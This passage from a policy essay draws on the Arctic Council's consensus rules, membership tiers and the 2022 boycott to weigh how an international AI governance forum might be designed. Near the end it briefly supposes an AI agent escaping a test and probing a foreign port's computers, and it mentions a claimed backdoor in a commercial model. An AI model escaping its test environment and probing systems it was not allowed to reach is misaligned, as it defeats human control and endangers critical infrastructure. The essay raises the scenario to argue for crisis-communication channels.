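China suspected that the agreement would benefit the coastal states at the expense of countries that fish far from home, but it joined anyway, which The Arctic Institute's article describes as a modest sacrifice. An equal seat probably made joining easier, since China could help shape the rules and the accompanying research programme. The parties, including Russia, have met in person every year since the agreement took effect, even though the Arctic Council's working groups cannot meet in person.

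China, Japan, South Korea and the EU had fishing fleets that could have ruined the fisheries agreement. India and Singapore are not parties to it, which suggests that the equal seats had more to do with fishing power than with fairness. The same four accepted a lower rank in the Arctic Council, where they had no comparable power and no binding duties.

The agreement is only one case, and an easy one in some respects. Its parties gave up a future opportunity rather than an existing industry. An AI agreement could require much more, and outsiders would then have a stronger reason to insist on a say.

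If a core group agreed only that its own companies must let outside experts test their most capable models before release, Brazil could accept observer status without much difficulty, because the rule would create no duties for it. If the core also wanted every country to keep untested models out of its data centres, Brazil would have to pass a law, inspect private companies and perhaps turn away investment. It would then be in much the same position as China was on Arctic fishing, and could reasonably demand an equal part in writing that rule.

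An AI forum could keep its membership separate from the list of parties to any agreement it produces. Observers could then follow the forum's ordinary work and become full negotiating parties whenever a proposal would bind them. But countries with few data centres and no leading developers have little power to insist on this arrangement. The core states might invite only those whose refusal would wreck the agreement, as the Arctic coastal states seem to have done.

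### Who would qualify for an AI core

The Arctic States can defend their privileges on the basis of geography. China has called itself a "near-Arctic state", but the United States ridiculed the term and insisted that there are only Arctic and non-Arctic states. Many governments could claim to be close to the leaders in AI, and geography could not settle those claims.

The Oxford memo by Velasco and colleagues suggests choosing members by their AI capabilities, companies, talent and regulation, but without setting thresholds. The table shows what would happen if founders did set them. It uses simple versions of three of these criteria and adds population, which supporters of wider representation might prefer.

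| Test | Who would pass | Who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | United States, China | Everyone else |
| Home to a leading developer of general-purpose AI | United States, China, France and possibly the United Kingdom and Canada | Most of Africa, Asia and Latin America |
| Binding national rules for AI developers | EU and China, among others | United States, at federal level |
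| More than 200 million people | India, China, United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | Every EU country, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea |

Computing power gives the clearest result, because the United States has roughly 75% of it and China 15%, according to the UN panel's figures reported by Tanner and colleagues. Lowering the threshold to 5% could add at most two members, and only if they held all of the remaining 10% between them. A threshold of 1% could add at most ten.

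These shares can also change quickly. Suppose a country has 2% of the world's large-scale computing power, just enough for a seat, and the world total doubles in a year. If the country expands its capacity by half, its share still falls to 1.5% and it loses the seat. A threshold based on a fixed amount of computing power would avoid this, but more countries would pass it each year until the core was no longer small.

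A test based on companies would have to define which country a company belongs to. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but American-owned. Setting aside several startups, the French company Mistral AI was the only one not American-owned among the companies whose executives France invited to the G7 summit in June 2026. If France's seat in a core depended on Mistral, France could lose that seat after a foreign takeover of the company.

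A test based on regulation would favor governments that have already accepted some limits on AI. But if it required binding rules, it would exclude the United States, whose federal framework for early government access to frontier models is voluntary. The founders would also have to decide whether a law counts when it passes or when it applies, which matters for the EU because in 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

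The population test admits seven countries with about half the world's people. Four of them, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, are not on the Oxford memo's list of 16. A core chosen this way has the best claim to represent those who live with the consequences of AI, and its membership would change slowly. But it would have little control over the most capable models apart from what its American and Chinese members allowed.

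If a country had to pass all four tests, China would be the only member. If passing one were enough, the core would have more than ten members, which is closer to what the memo proposes. Any workable list will probably mix several criteria, and the founders will have to choose the mix knowing which countries it admits. Excluded governments will know that the founders chose this way, so they are unlikely to see the result as neutral.

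Removing members would be harder still. The memo proposes that the core periodically review its criteria. If the core worked by consensus, a country that no longer met the criteria could veto its own removal, and a newly qualified country would need every member's approval to join. Membership would then only grow, and each addition would make agreement harder. Fixed terms would solve part of the problem, because a country whose term had ended would have to qualify again.

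### Lower tiers in Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, already has something like tiers. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026: the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama). This brought the signatories to 24. More than a dozen other countries took part as "affiliates", and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement.

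This is evidence that some governments will accept a lower rank on AI if the core has something they want. The United States can offer access to technology, investment and a market. In July 2026 it announced funding for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals. A pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities comes first, and if it succeeds, the system will expand to other Pax Silica countries.

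Outsiders can also become signatories to Pax Silica, which grew from 14 signatories to 24 at a single summit, whereas an Arctic Council observer can never become a member. A government may find it easier to accept affiliate status if it expects to sign later. Pax Silica also admitted the EU alongside three of its member states, the kind of double representation that worried people at Kiruna.

Membership of an AI core could also be based on a state's role in supply chains. The Netherlands has a small share of the world's computing power but is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Chip factories and their suppliers take years to build, so this test would be more stable than one based on computing power. It would also admit Taiwan, which makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member on the same terms as a state.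 A separate statement like the one in Washington might resolve this for a single text, but not for a permanent seat.

However, the affiliates have not had to accept much. The declaration is non-binding, and Tanner and colleagues do not describe any rules that affiliates must follow but had no say in writing. The same summit produced a more general statement in favour of AI-led growth, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. That is 11 more countries than signed up to Pax Silica, so some governments were evidently willing to endorse a text without joining the initiative.

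Pax Silica also has one dominant power, and the countries around it mostly want a better relationship with that power. An AI safety forum would need China as well, and China has shown no sign of accepting a place in the second tier of an American-led body. China would have to be in the core with the United States from the start.

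## Whether consensus survives conflict between major powers

An AI forum with both the United States and China in its core would have to keep working while the two quarrelled about other things. The Arctic Council has been trying to do this with the United States and Russia, either of which can block any decision. It got through 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, without much damage. It has done worse since 2019, and both the United States and Russia have caused the trouble.

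### The missing declaration of 2019

The Council's ministerial meetings had always ended with a joint declaration until May 2019, when ministers met in Rovaniemi and could not agree on one. This followed weeks of reports that the United States was resisting any climate language, according to Radio Canada International's *U.S. stonewalling on climate language scuttles Arctic Council declaration* (2019). Ministers instead issued a one-page statement that reaffirmed their commitment to peace, stability and constructive cooperation but did not mention climate change.

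Finland, which held the chairship, published what would have been the declaration as a statement by the chair, replacing "we" with "a majority of us" in the disputed passages, as Radio Canada International's *The Arctic Council Ministerial could have been worse* (2019) explained. Readers could see what most of the governments had wanted to agree to, but only a separate one-page text committed all eight, and it contained very little.

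The State Department denied that it had prevented a declaration. Pace Law Library's *U.S. Supposedly Blocked A Statement on Climate Change from the Arctic Council* reports the department's position that the shorter text differed from a declaration only in length and that ministers had still reached consensus. This is true in a narrow sense, since all eight agreed to the text, but drafters can nearly always get consensus if they are willing to delete enough.

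Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also told the meeting that the United States was not signing on to the Council's collective goal for black carbon. He added that the country had recently reported the largest cut in black carbon of any Arctic State. He objected to collective goals in general, which he said became meaningless once one country failed to comply.

The dispute over the declaration had ended by the next ministerial meeting, in Reykjavik in 2021. The United States had a new president by then, and ministers agreed on a declaration and a strategic plan running to 2030.

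### How the 2022 boycott worked

Russia held the chairship when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 3 March the other seven members announced that their representatives would not travel to Russia and that they were "temporarily pausing participation" in all the Council's meetings, including those of its working groups. Their *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022) also reiterated their support for the Council and its work.

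The seven governments stopped attending without anyone having used a veto, and the Council's rules then prevented either side from acting through it alone. Russia could not hold a meeting of ministers or senior officials by itself, because such meetings need six Arctic States. The other seven had enough members to meet, but any decision would have needed Russia's written confirmation.

Under majority voting, the other seven member states could have expelled Russia and kept meeting regularly, but the Council would have lost the largest country in the region. The Belfer Center brief, co-written by David Balton, a former head of the US delegation, argues that excluding Russia would probably lead to the Council's dissolution.

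The consensus rule protects members from expulsion but does not stop them from leaving. Russia withdrew from the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, a similar regional forum, in September 2023, and has indicated that it will stay in the Arctic Council only as long as it finds the Council constructive. The Quincy Institute's *Restraint and Diplomacy in Arctic Policy* suggests that Russia has stayed largely because the Council puts it on an equal footing with the United States. The veto is a large part of that equality, so consensus probably helped keep Russia in, both because the other members could not remove it and because it would have lost its veto by leaving.

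### A recovery in small steps

The Council restarted in stages, and most of them needed Russia's agreement.

| Date | Step | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Projects without Russian participation resume | The seven, under a work plan all eight had approved |
| May 2023 | Norway takes over the chairship from Russia | All eight |
| August 2023 | Working groups resume, in writing only | All eight |
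| February 2024 | Working groups may meet online | All eight |
| May 2025 | New work plans with 41 projects; Denmark takes over the chairship | All eight |

In June 2022, the seven states other than Russia resumed some of the Arctic Council's work in a way that avoided the consensus rule without breaking it. In the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation*, they limited themselves to projects that did not involve Russia and that ministers had already approved at Reykjavik, so they needed no new decision. About 60% of the Council's projects could continue on this basis. The seven could not add new ones, however, and the Belfer Center brief reports that the Council announced none between February 2022 and May 2025.

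Norway arranged the later steps mostly through private contacts with Moscow. It had long dealt with Russia on practical matters, including their shared border and fishing grounds. Denmark has no such tradition, so it may find the same job harder.

Russia protested but continued to cooperate. The Belfer Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation* records that on 14 February 2024 Russia announced it would suspend its annual payments until "real work" resumed with all members participating, though the later Belfer brief dates the suspension from 2022. Two weeks after the announcement, Russia joined the consensus on online meetings. High North News' *The Arctic Council With New Decisive Step Forward* reported that the change also covered project teams and expert groups, and that the working groups would phase it in over three to four months. All six working groups met online in the second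 half of 2024, according to the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Russia resumes partial participation in Arctic Council* (2025).

The seven Western members' refusal to meet Russians in person at the Council has been the main obstacle to a fuller recovery. They argue that such meetings would look like a return to normal relations. Yet they sit with Russian officials at the UN and the International Maritime Organization, and those that belong to the Arctic fisheries agreement meet Russia there in person. They may be stricter at the Council because it was a symbol of good relations, which makes staying away a stronger gesture. AI summits, with heads of government and group photographs, would be attractive to boycott for the same reason.

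### Climate language and Greenland

The United States objected to the words "climate change" again in May 2025, when Norway handed the chair to Denmark at Tromsø, but this time the governments avoided a breakdown. The agreed text, Global Affairs Canada's *Romssa-Tromsø statement 2025* (2025), refers to a "changing Arctic" and acknowledges that the region has warmed faster than the global average. The word "climate" appears only in a heading. The statement does not mention the war in Ukraine or black carbon, although 2025 was the target year for the Council's black carbon goal.

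By accepting these omissions, the members were able to agree on a programme of work. All eight states and the six permanent participants welcomed the 2025–2027 work plans, told officials to resume their review of the observers' role, and set up an informal group to plan a possible new body on wildland fires. In 2019 most members had preferred to record their climate text without the United States, but in 2025 they accepted vaguer wording, perhaps because another public failure would have done more harm to a Council that had barely restarted.

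The scientists did not have to use the ministers' wording. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the Council's 2004 climate assessment was updated in 2025, the same year that the Tromsø statement avoided naming the subject. This is some evidence for keeping technical reports separate from political texts, as long as the scientists' funding does not depend on the government that objects.

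The quarrel over Greenland concerned a member's territory. In 2025 and again in early 2026, President Donald Trump threatened to take the island. The second time, he refused to rule out military force and threatened tariffs on eight European countries unless Denmark gave it up. He backed down at the World Economic Forum in Davos and announced a "framework of a future deal". The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement in September 2026, but the Danish and Greenlandic parliaments had not ratified it by mid-October (Lanteigne, 2026, *Alone Together*).

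The Kingdom of Denmark took over the chairship in May 2025, so it was leading the Council during the second round of threats. In 2022 seven governments had called territorial integrity a core principle of the Council's work. Four years later one of them was threatening the territory of another, and the others did not pause the Council again. A threat is much less than an invasion, and a pause would have shut down Denmark's own chairship. Still, governments evidently decide case by case when a breach of principle is serious enough to stop meeting.

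The crisis also changed the pattern of disagreement within the Council. In 2022, seven members opposed Russia. *Transatlantic divides over security, development, climate emerge at Arctic assembly* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, reported that trust among the Western allies had not recovered by October 2026 despite the September agreement. Two major powers on the Council now object to different things, which strains a consensus body more than a single dissenter does.

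### The Council at the end of 2026

Ministers have not met since 2021. The Senior Arctic Officials have not held a formal meeting in person since Russia invaded Ukraine, although both recent changes of chairship took place at meetings of officials at that level, held wholly or partly online. The working groups still meet only online. Working group officials describe progress on projects as inconsistent and often slow, so the figure of 41 counts projects the members have agreed to attempt.

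Without regular meetings of senior officials, the working groups get little direction, and the chairship and the groups' own leaders have to coordinate the work. Budget cuts have left the secretariat less able to help them. These losses are hard to see from outside because they are mostly projects that were never proposed.

Scientists need measurements from Siberia and Russia's northern coast to properly track thawing permafrost and changes in the Arctic seas. Until February 2022, the Council was the best route to that data. Satellites can replace only some of the lost ground measurements, so researchers know less about when the region might cross a dangerous threshold.

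In September 2026 Vladislav Maslennikov, a department head at the Russian foreign ministry, said that the Western freeze seriously harmed the Council's effectiveness and authority, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council*, 2026). Nine days earlier, he had said that Russia was not trying to replace the Council with other platforms (Sputnik, *Russia Not Seeking to Replace Arctic Council With Other Platforms*, 2026).

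On 5 December 2026 Irina Strelnikova, an Arctic specialist at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, described the Council as the only multilateral platform left for all eight states. She saw no substantive dialogue there and little chance that it would resume soon. She made these comments in Sputnik's *专家：北极理事会框架内目前不大可能开展全面对话* (2026), after Russia adopted a new Arctic strategy that gives more weight to security.

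### Durable, or alive with little power

People who have worked with the Council tend to stress its durability. *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?* (Ophaug, 2026) reports on an anniversary podcast that credits the Council's survival to the consensus principle and the seats for Indigenous organisations. Mary Simon, the Canadian Inuk diplomat who helped found the Council, says there that its relevance "has not diminished. It has changed". At the 2025 meeting, the chair of the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2025) called it a testament to perseverance that all eight states and all six organisations were still members.

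The Council may survive because it no longer does much. Kommersant's *Семь бед, один совет* (2026), a Russian newspaper article marking the Council's 30th anniversary, recalls that people once called it the "shadow government of the Arctic". Much of its work is now frozen, and other countries are less inclined to treat it as having exclusive rights in the region. Balton and his co-author, who want to save the Council, also warn of its gradual decay.

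Both sides accept most of the same facts. The better test is whether the Council has led any government to do something difficult since 2022, and there is no obvious example. Membership also demands less than it did. Russia remains a member without paying its share of the secretariat's costs, and the United States could accept the 2025 statement because the other members removed wording it disliked. The Council's survival under these conditions is little evidence of how it would handle a demanding decision.

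But a mostly idle institution can still be worth keeping. The eight governments took almost seven years to create the Council after Mulroney's speech in 1989. If the war in Ukraine ends, they will already have rules, working groups and a secretariat. The quick recovery between 2019 and 2021 shows that a political blockage can disappear after one election. On balance, the record suggests that consensus helped the Council survive the conflict but did little to keep it useful.

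A long pause would do more harm to an AI forum than to the Arctic Council. Permafrost research suffers somewhat from a pause of several years, but most of its questions will still be there afterwards. The political freeze at the Council had lasted 57 months by December 2026. Even at the slower of the UN scientific panel's two rates, the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle would double eight times in that time. An AI forum that paused for as long would return to outdated test methods and definitions.

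A binding treaty does not reliably keep major powers cooperating during a conflict. The parties to the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement kept meeting, but Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty. The fisheries agreement may have been protected more by the fact that fishing near the North Pole has nothing to do with the parties' armed forces than by being legally binding.

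### What leaving out the military protected

A footnote in the Ottawa Declaration keeps arguments about military security out of the Council's meetings. In 2019 Pompeo wanted the Council to discuss strategic questions. The day before the ministerial meeting, he warned in a separate speech that China could use civilian research in the Arctic to strengthen its military presence, and he accused Russia of aggressive behaviour over the Northern Sea Route. China's Arctic envoy rejected the accusations. Ministers then failed to agree on climate change, which was within the Council's mandate, but they did not also have to negotiate a text on military security.

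The footnote excluding military security from the Arctic Council's agenda could not protect the Council from the war in Ukraine, because such an exclusion can limit what members discuss but not their reasons for refusing to attend. In 2022, the seven members other than Russia did not ask to put military security on the agenda. Radio Canada International's *Arctic Council resumes working group meetings, held virtually* explains that they accused Russia of violating sovereignty and territorial integrity, principles on which the Council rests.

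Separating the Council's work from military matters worked for as long as it did partly because the subjects were different. Governments can count salmon or measure soot without revealing much about their navies. Difficult cases were manageable too. Russia bases nuclear weapons and its Northern Fleet on the Kola Peninsula, yet the 2025 statement supports cooperation on radiological and nuclear emergencies, which lets members prepare for an accident without negotiating over the fleet.

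Excluding military matters also leaves the eight states without a forum of their own for discussing a dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft. The Quincy Institute brief recommends a hotline between the United States, Russia and China, and talks on reducing military exercises. Those proposals would fill a gap that the Council's founders left on purpose, because the United States would not have joined otherwise.

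### From Paris to Shenzhen

AI summits have no consensus rule, but their disputes over texts have ended in much the same ways as the Council's. At Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In his speech at the summit, US vice-president JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The result resembled Finland's 2019 statement, which most governments supported but a major power did not.

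The New Delhi summit in February 2026 ended more like the Council's meeting at Tromsø. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed its undemanding declaration. So with or without a formal veto, organisers got either a fuller text that a major power did not endorse or a thin one that everyone endorsed. A formal veto matters more for decisions to spend money or start a programme, because a dissenting government can then block work that the others want to do.

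Meanwhile, US and Chinese officials held a direct dialogue on AI in May 2024, and later that year the two countries agreed that human control over nuclear weapons was important. Formal talks then stopped for about two years. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as described in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to begin within four to eight weeks and to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

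On 19 September, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May meeting between Trump and Xi had led to no signed agreement on AI. Five days later, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had just held their first session, about four months after the May meeting, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Xi called for safeguards at the White House that week. According to Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, China's account of the White House meeting was that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

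The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The wording covers both an officer who spends an hour checking one proposed target and one who approves a list of 100 in a minute.

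Trump rejected global regulation of AI in the same week that Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump will apparently make limited arrangements with China that he would not accept from a world body. A consensus forum might suit him better than a regulator because he could block anything he disliked. But it would have to offer something that a private meeting with Xi does not.

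### Whether an AI forum could leave out military uses

The Arctic Council's founders excluded military matters so that rivals could cooperate on the rest. An AI forum that did the same would give up the subject on which its two most important members, the United States and China, have made some progress. Their clearest understandings on AI, in 2024 and 2026, both concern weapons or military decisions, and military risks may be where they most readily see a common danger.

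Many civilian subjects also have a military side. Testing whether a model can find flaws in power-grid software helps the grid's operator repair them, but it also shows an attacker what the model can do. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the US executive order and memorandum of June 2026 placed AI safety firmly within national security. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also describes how each side suspects the other's ordinary products. US officials have considered security reviews of Chinese models, and Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor.

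Xiao worries most that the United States or China could mistake an AI failure for an attack by the other. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and started probing a Chinese port's computers, officials in Beijing might have a few hours to decide whether the United States had ordered it. A forum that excluded any topic with a military aspect could not discuss whom those officials should call. Xiao proposes that agencies name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller system for crisis communication.

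A narrower exclusion might work, one that covers weapons, targeting and military command but leaves accidents, criminal misuse and the testing of general-purpose models within the forum's mandate. The founders should define the excluded subjects by how armed forces use AI, because a definition based on what a model can do would cover nearly every capable model. They should also decide who settles disputes about the boundary. If the agenda required consensus, one government could block any test it found awkward by calling it military.

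Governments could deal with the excluded subjects elsewhere. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggests extending the US–China understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia. Those talks would need different members from a forum on model testing, and failure in one would not necessarily stop the other. But the 2022 boycott suggests that a serious enough conflict would stop both.

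Technical meetings have the best chance of continuing. Xiao wants a joint working group that meets regularly, and says researchers need safe places to talk, online or in third countries. The Council's experience supports the idea, but meeting online slowed its working groups' work even though it kept the groups going. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University adds two conditions: China would not accept risk assessments on terms that the United States had set alone, and AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. A small core would satisfy the first condition more easily than the second.

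### Rules that could limit the damage

Tacit approval, under which silence by a deadline counts as consent, helps when governments are slow or distracted. The Belfer Center brief recommends that the Council use it for as many kinds of decision as possible. It would not have secured agreement on the 2019 declaration, because the United States was objecting openly. During a boycott, it could force absent governments to read every report and object in writing or let their rivals decide for them. An AI forum could require a minimum attendance before treating silence as consent.

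Founders should look at the quorum for the same reason. If the 16 countries and bodies on the Oxford memo's list needed 12 present to hold a meeting, any five could block it by staying away. The EU and its five member states on the list hold six seats, so they could block a meeting by themselves. Neither China nor the United States could do so without four others, although either could still refuse to confirm a decision.

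A formal right to opt out would let a forum adopt a measure while recording that one member does not accept it. Finland improvised something like this in 2019 with the phrase "a majority of us", and the United States in effect opted out when it declined the black carbon goal. Opting out works well for measures that are useful even with gaps, such as sharing reports of serious AI incidents, where 14 of 16 governments taking part would all still learn something. It works badly for limits on dangerous training, because a government that stays out may gain an advantage over those that comply. If the United States opted out of a rule on large computing clusters, the rule would not cover about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

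The resumption of June 2022 is the best precedent for a coalition of willing members. It was possible because all eight governments had approved the work plan before the crisis and had divided it into projects that could run separately. Suppose an AI forum approves 20 projects for two years and China takes part in eight of them. If the other members stop meeting Chinese officials after a confrontation over Taiwan, they could continue the remaining 12 without a new vote. To let this work continue for longer than it could in the Arctic Council, the founders could adopt a rule that keeps an approved plan in force until members agree on the next one.

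China might object to such a rule in advance because it would let the other members continue under the forum's name without China. The founders could offer every member the same protection by letting any group of, say, six members continue approved projects, but not start new ones, speak for the forum or change its rules. If the United States walked out, China and five partners could then use the rule too.
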